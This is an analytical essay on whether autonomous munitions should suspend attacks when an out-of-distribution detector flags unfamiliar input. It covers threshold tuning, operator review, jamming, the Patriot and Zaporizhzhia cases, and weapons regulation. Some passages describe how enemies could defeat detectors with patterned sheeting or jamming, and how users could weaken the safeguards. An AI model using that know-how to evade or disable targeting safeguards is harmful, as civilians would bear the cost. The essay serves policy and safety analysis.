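*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) says that a monitor in a car should ideally intervene only when necessary. Users who find most interventions unnecessary will probably make the function less sensitive. The table shows how lower sensitivity changes the results for the same 1,000 objects, assuming the detector's scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

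| Familiar objects flagged | Needless halts | Unfamiliar caught | Unfamiliar missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 19 | 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Function switched off | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Moving from the first row to the second removes 39 needless halts and adds two missed anomalies, which may be worthwhile for some missions. The next step removes only nine more halts and adds five more misses. A unit that adjusts the setting by feel has no obvious reason to stop at the second row.

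The people adjusting the setting will also notice needless halts far more than justified ones. If a munition needlessly halts an attack on a howitzer, the howitzer keeps shelling them, but they may never learn that a munition rightly halted an attack on a farmer. They will therefore be under pressure to reduce halts even when the function is working properly. An army could prevent the unit from changing the setting, or require a second person's permission to change it, as Arkin's governor did for its permanent rules, but a unit that finds the function annoying can still choose a weapon without it.

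It would be better to make a false alarm less disruptive. A loitering munition can circle and look again from another angle, which is equivalent to Cofer's order to slow down. If the munition abandons the attack only when both looks raise a flag, and the errors on the two looks are independent, the 49 needless halts fall to two or three and the misses rise from one to two. The gain will be smaller in practice, because whatever caused the first flag, such as a freshly ploughed field, will probably cause the second.

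### When the enemy wants the weapon to stop

An enemy who learns what triggers the detector can make a munition hold fire, for example by covering howitzers in patterned sheeting so that they look unfamiliar. This takes less skill than imitating an ambulance, because there are many ways to look unfamiliar.

Suppose the sheeting makes a detector flag 80 percent of howitzers as unfamiliar instead of 5 percent. Of 100 munitions that each find a howitzer, about 20 would attack instead of 95. The attacker would then be tempted to switch the detector off. That would remove the protection for every farmer in the area, and civilians would suffer the worst harm from the howitzer crews' trick.

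The usual argument for stopping, that wasting munitions is better than killing civilians, is strong for a loitering munition that can circle or return. It fails for a ship's missile-defence gun, because an enemy who can make a missile look unfamiliar enough to stop the gun can sink the ship.

In some cases, the detector may only reveal a problem that already existed. The same sheeting might also confuse a weapon without a detector, which would then miss the howitzer or, worse, mistake something else for a target. But a classifier may still recognise a howitzer under sheeting that its detector flags, and in those cases the detector gives the enemy a defence that would not otherwise exist.

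Armies can make it harder, for a while, for an enemy to trigger halts on purpose by keeping the detector's settings classified and varying them between batches, so that a trick tested on one captured munition does not work on all of them. A munition that can still communicate can report where it halted. After ten halts over the same orchard, a commander could suspect that someone there was trying to cause them and send a reconnaissance drone to look.

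The law limits some of these tricks, but an attacker still has to take them into account. Under Additional Protocol I, armies may camouflage their guns, but they may not use civilians as shields or misuse the red cross. Under Article 51(8), one side's violations do not release the other from its own duties, including precautions in attack. An attacker who finds red crosses painted on howitzers therefore cannot simply program its munitions to disregard red crosses, and someone would have to look more closely at each vehicle.

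### Asking an operator, and losing the link

A person can often see at once that a shape the weapon doesn't recognise is a howitzer under a sheet, so many designs would halt and send an image to an operator. The US directive on autonomous weapons allows either ending the engagement or seeking an operator's input. In Scharre's terms, a weapon that halts and asks is fully autonomous until it flags an unfamiliar input, and semi-autonomous after that because it waits for approval.

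Asking an operator recovers many of the lost targets, but it is not always safer for civilians than halting alone. Assume that, of the same 1,000 objects, the 980 familiar ones are military and the 20 unfamiliar ones are civilian. If the munition halts alone, it spares 49 lawful targets and may strike the one civilian object that the detector missed. If an operator instead reviews the flagged objects, correctly approving 45 of the 49 lawful targets but mistakenly approving one of the 19 civilian objects, the munition loses only four lawful targets but may strike two civilian objects. These are the one the operator approved and the one the detector missed, which the operator never sees.

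In this example, "attack" is the right answer to 72 percent of the questions, which makes such mistakes more likely because an operator who is tired or in a hurry may start approving everything. At a minute each, the 68 questions would also take more than an hour. Scharre points out that a person's correction is delayed by the communications link and by the time needed to understand what has gone wrong. A loitering munition can wait through that delay, unlike a missile in its last seconds of flight.

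If jamming cuts the link, the weapon must follow a rule that people chose before launch. A rule that silence means no attack makes the munition halt on its own, but it also lets the enemy protect any flagged howitzer with a jammer. The opposite rule, that silence means permission, lets the munition attack all 68 flagged objects, including 19 civilian ones. The enemy could then use jamming to remove the human check in exactly the cases that the designers had considered too doubtful for the machine. For a weapon used over farmland, the first rule is much easier to justify.

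When the link fails, a weapon that needs approval for every strike loses all 1,000 engagements, while one that needs approval only for flagged objects loses 68. Armies that want autonomous weapons because they expect jamming would therefore keep most of the capability they wanted. They would also keep the risk from missed anomalies, because the weapon would not request approval for anomalies it failed to flag.

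A munition with enough fuel could also fly out of the jammed area, send its question and come back with the answer. By then the howitzer may have moved and a tractor may be standing in its place, so the munition would have to identify the object again before attacking. Jamming may also block satellite navigation, leaving the munition to navigate by landmarks or inertial sensors, whose errors grow with time. The fallback sites on its map then become less safe the longer it flies, because it is more likely to miss the empty field that people chose for it.

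## Would self-suspension have prevented known failures?

Attacks that went wrong are a rougher but more realistic test of self-suspension than laboratory results, because investigators have examined what the system registered and how long its users had to respond. The questions for each case are whether the input was unfamiliar, whether the anomaly was visible in data the system held, whether there was time to stop, and whether stopping would have prevented the harm.

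None of the accounts below mentions an OOD detector, so the answers are estimates of what one would have done. The accounts are also one-sided, because investigators study attacks that killed the wrong people, not attacks that a weapon needlessly broke off. They can therefore show the harm that self-suspension might have prevented, but not the harm it would have caused by stopping attacks needlessly.

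### A Tornado that fitted the profile of a missile

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait as it returned from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, the battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The Patriot crew then fired in self-defence.

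Scharre points out that the Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon that night, because an operator approved the launch. But its software had classified the target, and the operator accepted the classification.

The software followed rules written by people rather than learned from examples. It recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. A detector that compared the track with the target profile would therefore have found a good match. A detector trained on ordinary air traffic would probably have treated the track as familiar too, because friendly jets routinely descended towards that base. The board of inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been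 much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Broad flight criteria and unreliable IFF can together lead a battery to mistake friendly aircraft for missiles, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past the battery for every hostile missile. The criteria fit every missile and one friendly aircraft in 100, and one friendly aircraft in ten fails to answer an IFF signal. Ten friendly aircraft then fit the criteria and one of them does not reply, so the battery classifies two objects as missiles and is right about one. If the criteria fitted only one friendly aircraft in 1,000, the expected number of mistakes would fall from 1 to 0.1, and about 91 percent of the classifications would be right. Scharre quotes a US Defense Science Board task force that found IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, so a missing reply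 was weak evidence that an object was hostile.

The Ministry of Defence's summary suggests that the misclassification, the IFF failure and the operator's mistake were closely linked, although Scharre describes them as failures of three independent systems. The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria for the classification, and the board concluded that a reply on the encrypted channel would have prevented the misclassification. The operator then relied on that classification. A single fault in the Tornado, most likely in the IFF's power supply, therefore undermined all three safeguards. A self-stopping function that used the same inputs might well have failed too.

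The battery lacked information that could have contradicted the classification. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to identify the Tornado as friendly. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF channel, although a power failure in the aircraft might have disabled that channel too. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for aircraft returning to its base. Software that held those procedures could have detected that the supposed missile's track matched them.

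The crew had about one minute to decide, and the board found that if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A rule to wait and check again would probably have saved both airmen, even without a detector. For example, the software could have withheld permission to fire until the track had met the criteria for most of that minute. But launching late against a real missile leaves less time to fire a second interceptor if the first one misses. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system rather than wait.

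US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) from DVIDS, the US military's news service. The British inquiry also found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement. Preventing the shootdown would have required different rules or a fix to the aircraft. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every way it could fail.

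### A false track and a Navy jet

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In Scharre's account, which draws partly on correspondence with an Army researcher, the Army had kept Patriot batteries on standby since the loss of the Tornado so that they could not fire automatically. One battery then registered an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The false track probably came from electromagnetic interference, possibly because units had set up their radars in an unusual arrangement. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready to prepare for an engagement, but the battery was in automatic-fire mode, so it launched an interceptor. Army investigators could not explain why the interceptor hit the F/A-18. The interceptor's seeker, the sensor that guides it to the target, may have locked onto the jet because it was nearby.

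This case began with interference, a genuine anomaly that can leave traces, such as a track that a neighbouring radar does not register. Scharre does not say whether the battery had any such data. If the false track met every criterion for a ballistic missile, a detector would not have flagged it, just as it would not have flagged the Tornado.

Context can sometimes expose such a track. In 1983, as Scharre recounts, Soviet satellites picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds, and the warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be an error because a first strike with only five missiles made no sense. A designer could program that check into a machine, but only if they thought of it beforehand.

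The standby order in effect suspended the battery's fire until the operator lifted it. The operator either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic-fire mode, so lifting standby, which was meant as preparation, amounted to an order to fire. A weapon that suspends its own attacks could fail in the same way if the command to resume searching also restored its permission to strike.

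There might have been one more chance to stop the attack after launch. If the seeker did lock onto the F/A-18, which remains unconfirmed, the interceptor was chasing an object much slower than a ballistic missile. In Sari's terms, this would have been a failure of individuation, because the interceptor struck a different object from the one the battery had selected. An interceptor that compared the speed of the object in its seeker with the speed of the original track could have disarmed or destroyed itself, though it would probably have had only seconds to do so.

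The two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the Patriot's 11 engagements during the invasion. But they were very rare compared with the opportunities for error, since the Army had deployed 60 batteries and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board's task force put the possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft in the millions. With two million encounters, the failure rate would be one in a million. A detector that ran on every encounter and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would raise about 20,000 false alarms, and crews would soon ignore it. A second check that ran only when the system was about to fire would have run 11 times. It might have prevented both shootdowns, but it would have delayed the other nine launches.

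### The drone at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer's (2026) New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports the conclusions of drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They believe that operators programmed the drone, a fixed-wing Molniya, to fly to that station, and that onboard software then chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. In earlier drones, a pilot selected the target and software only steered the last stretch towards it.

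The evidence that no person chose the tanks is fairly strong, although it comes from one side in the war. Investigators found no antennas on the drones, and air-defence officials said that none of the half-dozen in the group was emitting radio signals. Each recovered drone that reporters saw contained a small commercial Nvidia computer. Ukrainian officials said that the computer in the attack was unencrypted, so they could examine its terrain images and the code that specified what to attack, including propane tanks. A missing antenna would prove little on its own, because a drone can fly a preset route without one, but El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos*, a Spanish version of the investigation, explains that such a drone would not need the Nvidia computer. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a news summary of the same investigation, notes that the newspaper's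 article shows the wreckage of two other drones, not of the one that killed three people.

If the investigators are right, the software was heading for the kind of object that its developers had trained it to attack. A propane tank at a petrol station would be one of the most familiar inputs it could receive, so an out-of-distribution detector would probably not have flagged it. A stricter confidence threshold would not have helped either, because the software had identified the tank correctly.

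The fault lay in what people had told the weapon to attack. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. *Russia hits over 200 Ukrainian petrol stations in June-July campaign* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) cites CNN for that count. Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor counted 54 strikes aimed at the city's petrol stations in 24 days, according to a CNN analysis carried by KQ2, an American television station. Self-suspension can stop an attack that a weapon's users did not intend, but it does not protect civilians when those users intend to hit a petrol station.

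The drone's training makes it less certain that a detector would have raised no alarm. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone had learned to track objects in virtual reality. If its developers had trained a detector on the same computer-generated scenes, it might have flagged almost every real street as unfamiliar, because real light, dirt and camera noise differ from simulated ones. The drone would then have halted constantly, and the developers would probably have loosened the threshold until the drone attacked again.

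The drone never reached the tanks. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. A navigation error therefore killed them, and detecting such an error requires a monitor that compares the drone's path with obstacles ahead. The drone's camera may have had the wall in view for several seconds, but none of these reports describes the footage.

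Suppose the drone flew at 25 metres a second and could bank at 45 degrees. Its turning radius would be v²/g, or 625/9.8, about 64 metres, so a quarter turn away from the wall would carry it 64 metres forward. If the monitor needed a third of a second to confirm the danger, it would have to detect the wall at least 72 metres away. Closer than that, the drone could only disarm its warhead. Disarming would probably have saved the three people, because the drone exploded "in a hail of shrapnel", as Kramer describes it.

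But if the drone had flown round the building and carried on, it would have tried to blow up propane tanks at a petrol station. An obstacle monitor would reliably have saved lives only if it had made the drone abandon the attack.

Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia's defenders now place plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. This is the same trick as covering a howitzer to trigger a detector, but here it protects civilians. A drone with an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector might hold fire at a covered tank. Without one, it might fail to recognise the tank and select something else at the station, such as a pump.

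### A developer's claim about Ukrainian drones

Ukraine has tested similar weapons. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told The New York Times that a fully autonomous system had recently targeted fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea and had killed no civilians.

An earlier test became public in June 2026. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described it in an interview with New Scientist. According to *Украински AI*, a Bulgarian report on the interview, ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut in 2024 with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers without human intervention. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the claim as unconfirmed.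 The account comes from one developer, who has a stake in it because he wants Ukraine to change its rules against fully autonomous targeting.

If the account is accurate, the instruction made novelty detection largely irrelevant. A weapon set to attack everything has a target profile that excludes almost nothing, so it would attack an object even if its software registered the object as unfamiliar.

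### The school in Minab

The US strike in February 2026 on the school beside a military compound in Minab, Iran, may not have involved an autonomous weapon or any AI. The United States has not said whether it used AI. Reports point to outdated target data, so a target list may still have classified the building as military after it had come into civilian use.

Outdated data can look normal. When a building's use changes, its stored coordinates, category and photograph are still correctly formatted and plausible. A weapon that only flies to coordinates never examines the building, so it has nothing to compare with the record. A weapon with a camera can compare the building with the stored photograph, but if the outside has not changed, the two will match and seem to confirm the target, even though the building's correct label has changed.

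The comparison can reveal a change of use only if the change left visible marks, such as a playground or a new wall between the building and the compound. Most visible changes, such as new trees or a repaired roof, do not affect a building's legal status, so a detector that halted at every difference would also stop many lawful attacks. A detector that halted only at signs of a school would have to recognise those signs and treat them as grounds for stopping. In the Vals AI tests, Claude Opus 5.5 usually marked this school as a target.

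The age of a record is easier to check than its content. If 2 percent of the buildings on a target list change from military to civilian use each year, the chance that a record is still right after t years is 0.98ᵗ. After ten years that chance is about 82 percent, so nearly one record in five would be wrong. If an attacker requires 99 percent certainty, as in the earlier example of the howitzer-hunting munition, each record expires after about six months, because 0.98ᵗ = 0.99 when t is about 0.5.

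Planning software or the weapon itself could enforce that limit by rejecting older records. This requires an accurate record of when somebody last checked the building, but no camera or learned detector. If an analyst copies an old record into a new database and the software stamps it with the current date, the record will pass.

People also have far more time for this check than a weapon does. A fixed site can stay on a target list for months or years, and NATO's procedure for planned strikes already assigns staff to check whether the intelligence is current. A weapon in flight would be poorly placed to catch the mistake, because it may carry only the data that misled the planners.

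### The answers compared

The table leaves out the Ukrainian test, for which there is only one developer's account. The entry for Minab assumes that the reports of outdated data are correct.

| Case | Was the input unfamiliar? | Was the anomaly visible in data the system held? | Was there time to stop? | Would stopping have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | No, it met the broad criteria for a missile | Not at first, but the changing flight path would probably have revealed it | Yes, about a minute | Probably, even if the crew had only delayed firing |
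| F/A-18, 2003 | Yes, in the sense that the track was false | Unknown for the track; possibly in the interceptor's seeker | Unknown before launch; probably seconds afterwards | Yes before launch; possibly afterwards |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Probably not, if the target was a propane tank | Not for the target; possibly for the wall | Probably a few seconds | Probably, if the drone had disarmed or abandoned the attack |
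| Minab, 2026 | Probably not | Only through the record's age or a visible change to the building | Yes before launch; unknown in flight | Yes, but the data may have given no reason to stop |

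## What governments require, and how a self-stopping function could be proved

The failures above suggest that requiring a weapon to be able to stop achieves little unless something triggers the stop. Governments have written several texts on autonomous weapons, and nearly all the provisions on stopping cover the ability to stop rather than what triggers it.

### The US directive

The U.S. Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, the area and the "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If jamming has cut the link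 to the operator, the weapon can only end the engagement.

This comes close to requiring self-suspension, but the trigger is a breach of the commander's limits. A munition searching farmland for howitzers can use a clock and a navigation system to detect when its time is up or it has left its area. It could also measure the light if the commander had limited the attack to daylight. Attacking a combine harvester in a permitted field at a permitted hour would breach none of these limits. The type of target is arguably also an operational constraint, and attacking a harvester would go against the commander's intention, but a munition whose classifier has labelled the harvester a howitzer has no sign of the breach.

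The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable", calls for AI with "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences", and for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. Avoiding the mistaken killing of a farmer, for example, requires recognising before the strike that the object may not be a howitzer. An OOD detector or an operator watching a screen could meet the principle, and the wording does not favour either.

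Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against incoming objects, such as a ship's missile-defence gun, are exempt, but the howitzer-hunting munition needs approval.

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. On 13 August, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives under the department's new name, still showed the January 2023 version. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The lack of a public announcement is only weak evidence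 that it did not, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them.

The memorandum calls for robust AI, and defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Developers could interpret this definition in two ways. One could take it as a reason to keep attacking when the inputs are unfamiliar, since a munition that suspends its attack has stopped performing its mission. Another could count a justified halt as good performance.

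Congress may turn parts of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that a Senate committee approved in June. The draft would require ways to intervene in or terminate an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. Manual control does not help when operators cannot communicate with the weapon. The House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon, and it is uncertain whether Congress will pass the Senate's rules.

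### NATO and the Political Declaration

NATO adopted its principles for military AI in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. NATO's principle of governability, which closely resembles the American one, calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines, the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

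The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration lists the same abilities as examples of safeguards against failure. Neither text is legally binding.

All three texts give unintended behaviour as the reason for switching a system off. This works for a munition that flies outside its area, because people can see the misbehaviour before anyone is hurt. But a munition that mistakes a harvester for a howitzer still searches, tracks and dives as its designers intended, so the explosion may be the first unintended behaviour that anyone could observe.

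### The Geneva text

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. An expert group, the GGE on LAWS, has drafted elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025), in the December 2025 draft, says that states should ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" have mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

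The "or" lets a state fit a radio switch or an automatic mechanism without the other. If it fitted only the switch, jamming would leave the weapon unstoppable, and if it fitted only a timer, nobody could stop the weapon early. The clause doesn't specify what should trigger the automatic mechanisms, so a munition that destroyed itself after two hours would comply, even if it attacked every harvester it found before then.

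Other clauses of the draft would cover that munition, but they do so by restricting its users. Users may not use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. They should confine it to military objects within a defined perimeter, limit how long it operates and how many engagements it undertakes, and have a person assess the legal obligations. The draft also states that the law of armed conflict imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". This is closer to the ICRC's position than to Sari's, although it does not rule his out.

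The chair's team had already changed the draft by late January (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*), and delegations debated it again in March. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, so the adopted wording on deactivation may differ from the December draft. According to a United Nations transcript from the following week, the group had agreed on a set of elements "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether they would become binding. Türkiye said at the group's closing session, according to another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control. On that reading, a state could still use a weapon that is out of contact with its operators.

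The report then went to the CCW's Review Conference, which opened on 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had urged states to give themselves one year to negotiate a binding protocol. States instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and the conference settled on "develop". The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed out that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

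The table compares the texts. For Geneva, it uses the December 2025 draft.

| Text | Required of the machine | Required of people | Must the weapon recognise an unfamiliar input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | End the engagement or ask an operator if it cannot keep within the commander's limits | Judgement over the use of force, testing, legal review, senior approval | Not expressly; "governable" could imply it |
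| NATO principles and Political Declaration | Allow detection of unintended consequences, and disengagement or deactivation | Responsibility, judgement and care | Not expressly, for the same reason |
| Geneva draft | Allow timely deactivation, or stop itself by some mechanism, or both | Anticipate and limit the effects, assess legality, restrict targets, time and area | No |

States could use the next two years to add a trigger for suspension. They might, for example, require a weapon to suspend its attack when its sensor data fall outside the conditions it was tested in. They would then have to decide how well it must do this and how to check.

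### A treaty with numbers

The CCW already contains one such standard. The Technical Annex to its landmine protocol, as amended in 1996, covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it inert, usually a battery that runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

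If the two mechanisms fail independently and one mine in ten fails to destroy itself, these figures allow the backup to fail in no more than one of every 100 such cases, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. An army that scattered 100,000 mines could leave up to 10,000 on the ground after a month, but no more than 100 could still work after four months.

A manufacturer can test this standard because the trigger is the passage of time, which doesn't vary between mines or countries. Heat, damp, age and the shock of landing may affect the mechanism, but engineers can list and reproduce these conditions. They can also agree on the result, because they only need to check whether the mine still works after 120 days.

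An anomaly detector must respond to many kinds of input, such as harvesters, ambulances, fog and patterned sheeting, and may miss some more often than others. A single miss rate for all of them therefore depends on the mixture in the test. Testers may also disagree about whether a munition should have suspended its attack, for instance on a howitzer in light fog. An enemy can also look for inputs that make the detector fail, which isn't possible with a battery.

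### How many trials it takes

Suppose that a mechanism fails with probability p each time and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

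p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were any higher than this, the testers would have had at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. The exact formula gives these numbers:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10 | 29 |
| More than 1 in 100 | 299 |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

A single failure raises the number of tests required from 2,995 to about 4,740. Engineers can avoid most of this testing if a system has two independent safeguards. For the mines, 29 successful tests of the self-destruction mechanism and 299 of the backup would support the combined limit of one in 1,000, a total of 328 tests instead of 2,995.

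A detector that catches 95 percent of anomalies would miss about 150 in 3,000 trials and fall far short of the mines' standard. The near-anomaly results for photographs and ships were much worse. A test could still measure a more modest detection rate quite precisely. If a detector missed 150 of 3,000 anomalies, its true miss rate for anomalies like those in the test would probably lie between 4.2 and 5.8 percent.

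That condition limits what the figure means. Suppose the 3,000 images show 30 kinds of vehicle, 100 times each, and the detector either catches a kind every time or misses it every time. The testers have then in effect run 30 trials, not 3,000. Even if the detector caught all 30 kinds, they could conclude only that it misses no more than about one kind in ten. That conclusion also requires the 30 to have been picked at random from all the kinds the munition might encounter, and nobody has a list of those.

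Testing each kind separately would avoid the averaging but require many more trials. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 for each of 40 kinds of civilian vehicle would take about 120,000 successful trials. At ten a day, live trials would take more than 30 years, so most would have to be simulations or replays of recorded images. A detector can flag a simulated vehicle as unfamiliar only because it is simulated, and would then pass the test without showing that it would flag a real one.

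Engineers could try to save trials, as they do with mines, by treating the classifier and the detector as two safeguards and multiplying their failure rates. Testers would then have to measure the detector on the vehicles that the classifier gets wrong, because those look most like howitzers and the detector may miss more of them. Suppose that a munition finds an unfamiliar civilian vehicle on one flight in five, and its classifier labels 5 percent of such vehicles as howitzers. If the detector misses 40 percent of those mislabelled vehicles, the chance of a wrongful strike is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.4, or four in 1,000 flights. If it misses only 10 percent of unfamiliar vehicles overall, using that rate instead would give one in 1,000. To collect 299 mislabelled vehicles at a rate of 5 percent, testers would need about 6,000 unfamiliar vehicles.

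### What a legal review could accept

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its directive also requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons. Neither text sets a minimum standard for how well a weapon must detect anomalies. The directive assigns one official to oversee research into "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but does not specify any thresholds.

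The more a review's conclusion relies on the detector, the stronger the evidence it needs that the detector works. If lawyers approve a munition only for open desert, where nothing civilian could match its target profile, they do not need the detector to work, and it can be an extra safeguard even if its test results are modest. If they approve the same munition for farmland because the detector will flag the harvesters, the detector's miss rate becomes part of the legal argument. That argument would be very hard to support on present evidence from photographs and radar images.

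Engineers can test whether the munition responds to a flag much as they would test a mine's timer. They send an artificial flag to its control software and check whether it breaks off the attack in time and reaches its fallback state. If it succeeds in all of 299 independent trials, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100 under the conditions tested. They can test a limit on flight time or area in much the same way. A reviewer could accept these results as good evidence that the munition stops when it receives a flag or reaches a limit, but they are no evidence that the detector raises a flag when it should.

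A reviewer could ask for the detector's results on vehicles that the developers had never seen. An independent team would choose the vehicles, keep them secret, and report the misses separately for each kind of protected object. The team would also have to replace the vehicles between rounds of testing, because developers who keep adjusting a detector until it passes are in effect training it on the test. The directive's requirement that weapons work "against adaptive adversaries" would justify a further round, in which a team playing the enemy tries to make the munition attack the wrong object or suspend an attack on a valid target.

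Even good results would justify only a limited approval. A reviewer might clear the munition for one region and season, at one detector setting, with a written list of the objects it tends to miss. Commanders need that list to judge before launch whether any of those objects could be in the area. The Geneva draft likewise provides that users should understand the weapons' capabilities and limitations, and mentions realistic simulations as part of testing.

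Pressure for speed may work against such reviews. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo in September 2026 saying lawyers should finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November, which may have changed the details. Ten days could be enough to read a test report, but not to discover that the tests left out ambulances and then repeat them. That risk is smaller for weapons that shoot at drones than for weapons that search for vehicles. Liang also reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds.

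### When an update needs a new review

Under the US directive, a modified weapon needs new senior approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The Geneva draft would have states review modifications that significantly change a weapon's anticipated effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets. The September memo bars the US military services from repeating a safety review of a counter-drone weapon for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

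Each of these rules depends on whether a change is substantial, significant or material. An engineer can often judge this for conventional hardware from the drawings, but a small amount of retraining can change a learned classifier's results in ways that nobody can predict from the code. The results of Krumpl and colleagues imply that an update to the classifier alone can also weaken the detector.

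A workable rule would be to repeat the detector's tests after every change to the learned software, and to hold a new legal review if the results fall outside the limits in the original review. Adding a target or widening the permitted area should also require a new legal review, regardless of the test results, because it changes what the lawyers approved.

The detector's threshold needs the same treatment, even though it may be a single number in a settings file. If a unit made the detector less sensitive in the field to avoid needless halts, the unit would be using what is, for legal purposes, a different weapon from the one the lawyers had reviewed.

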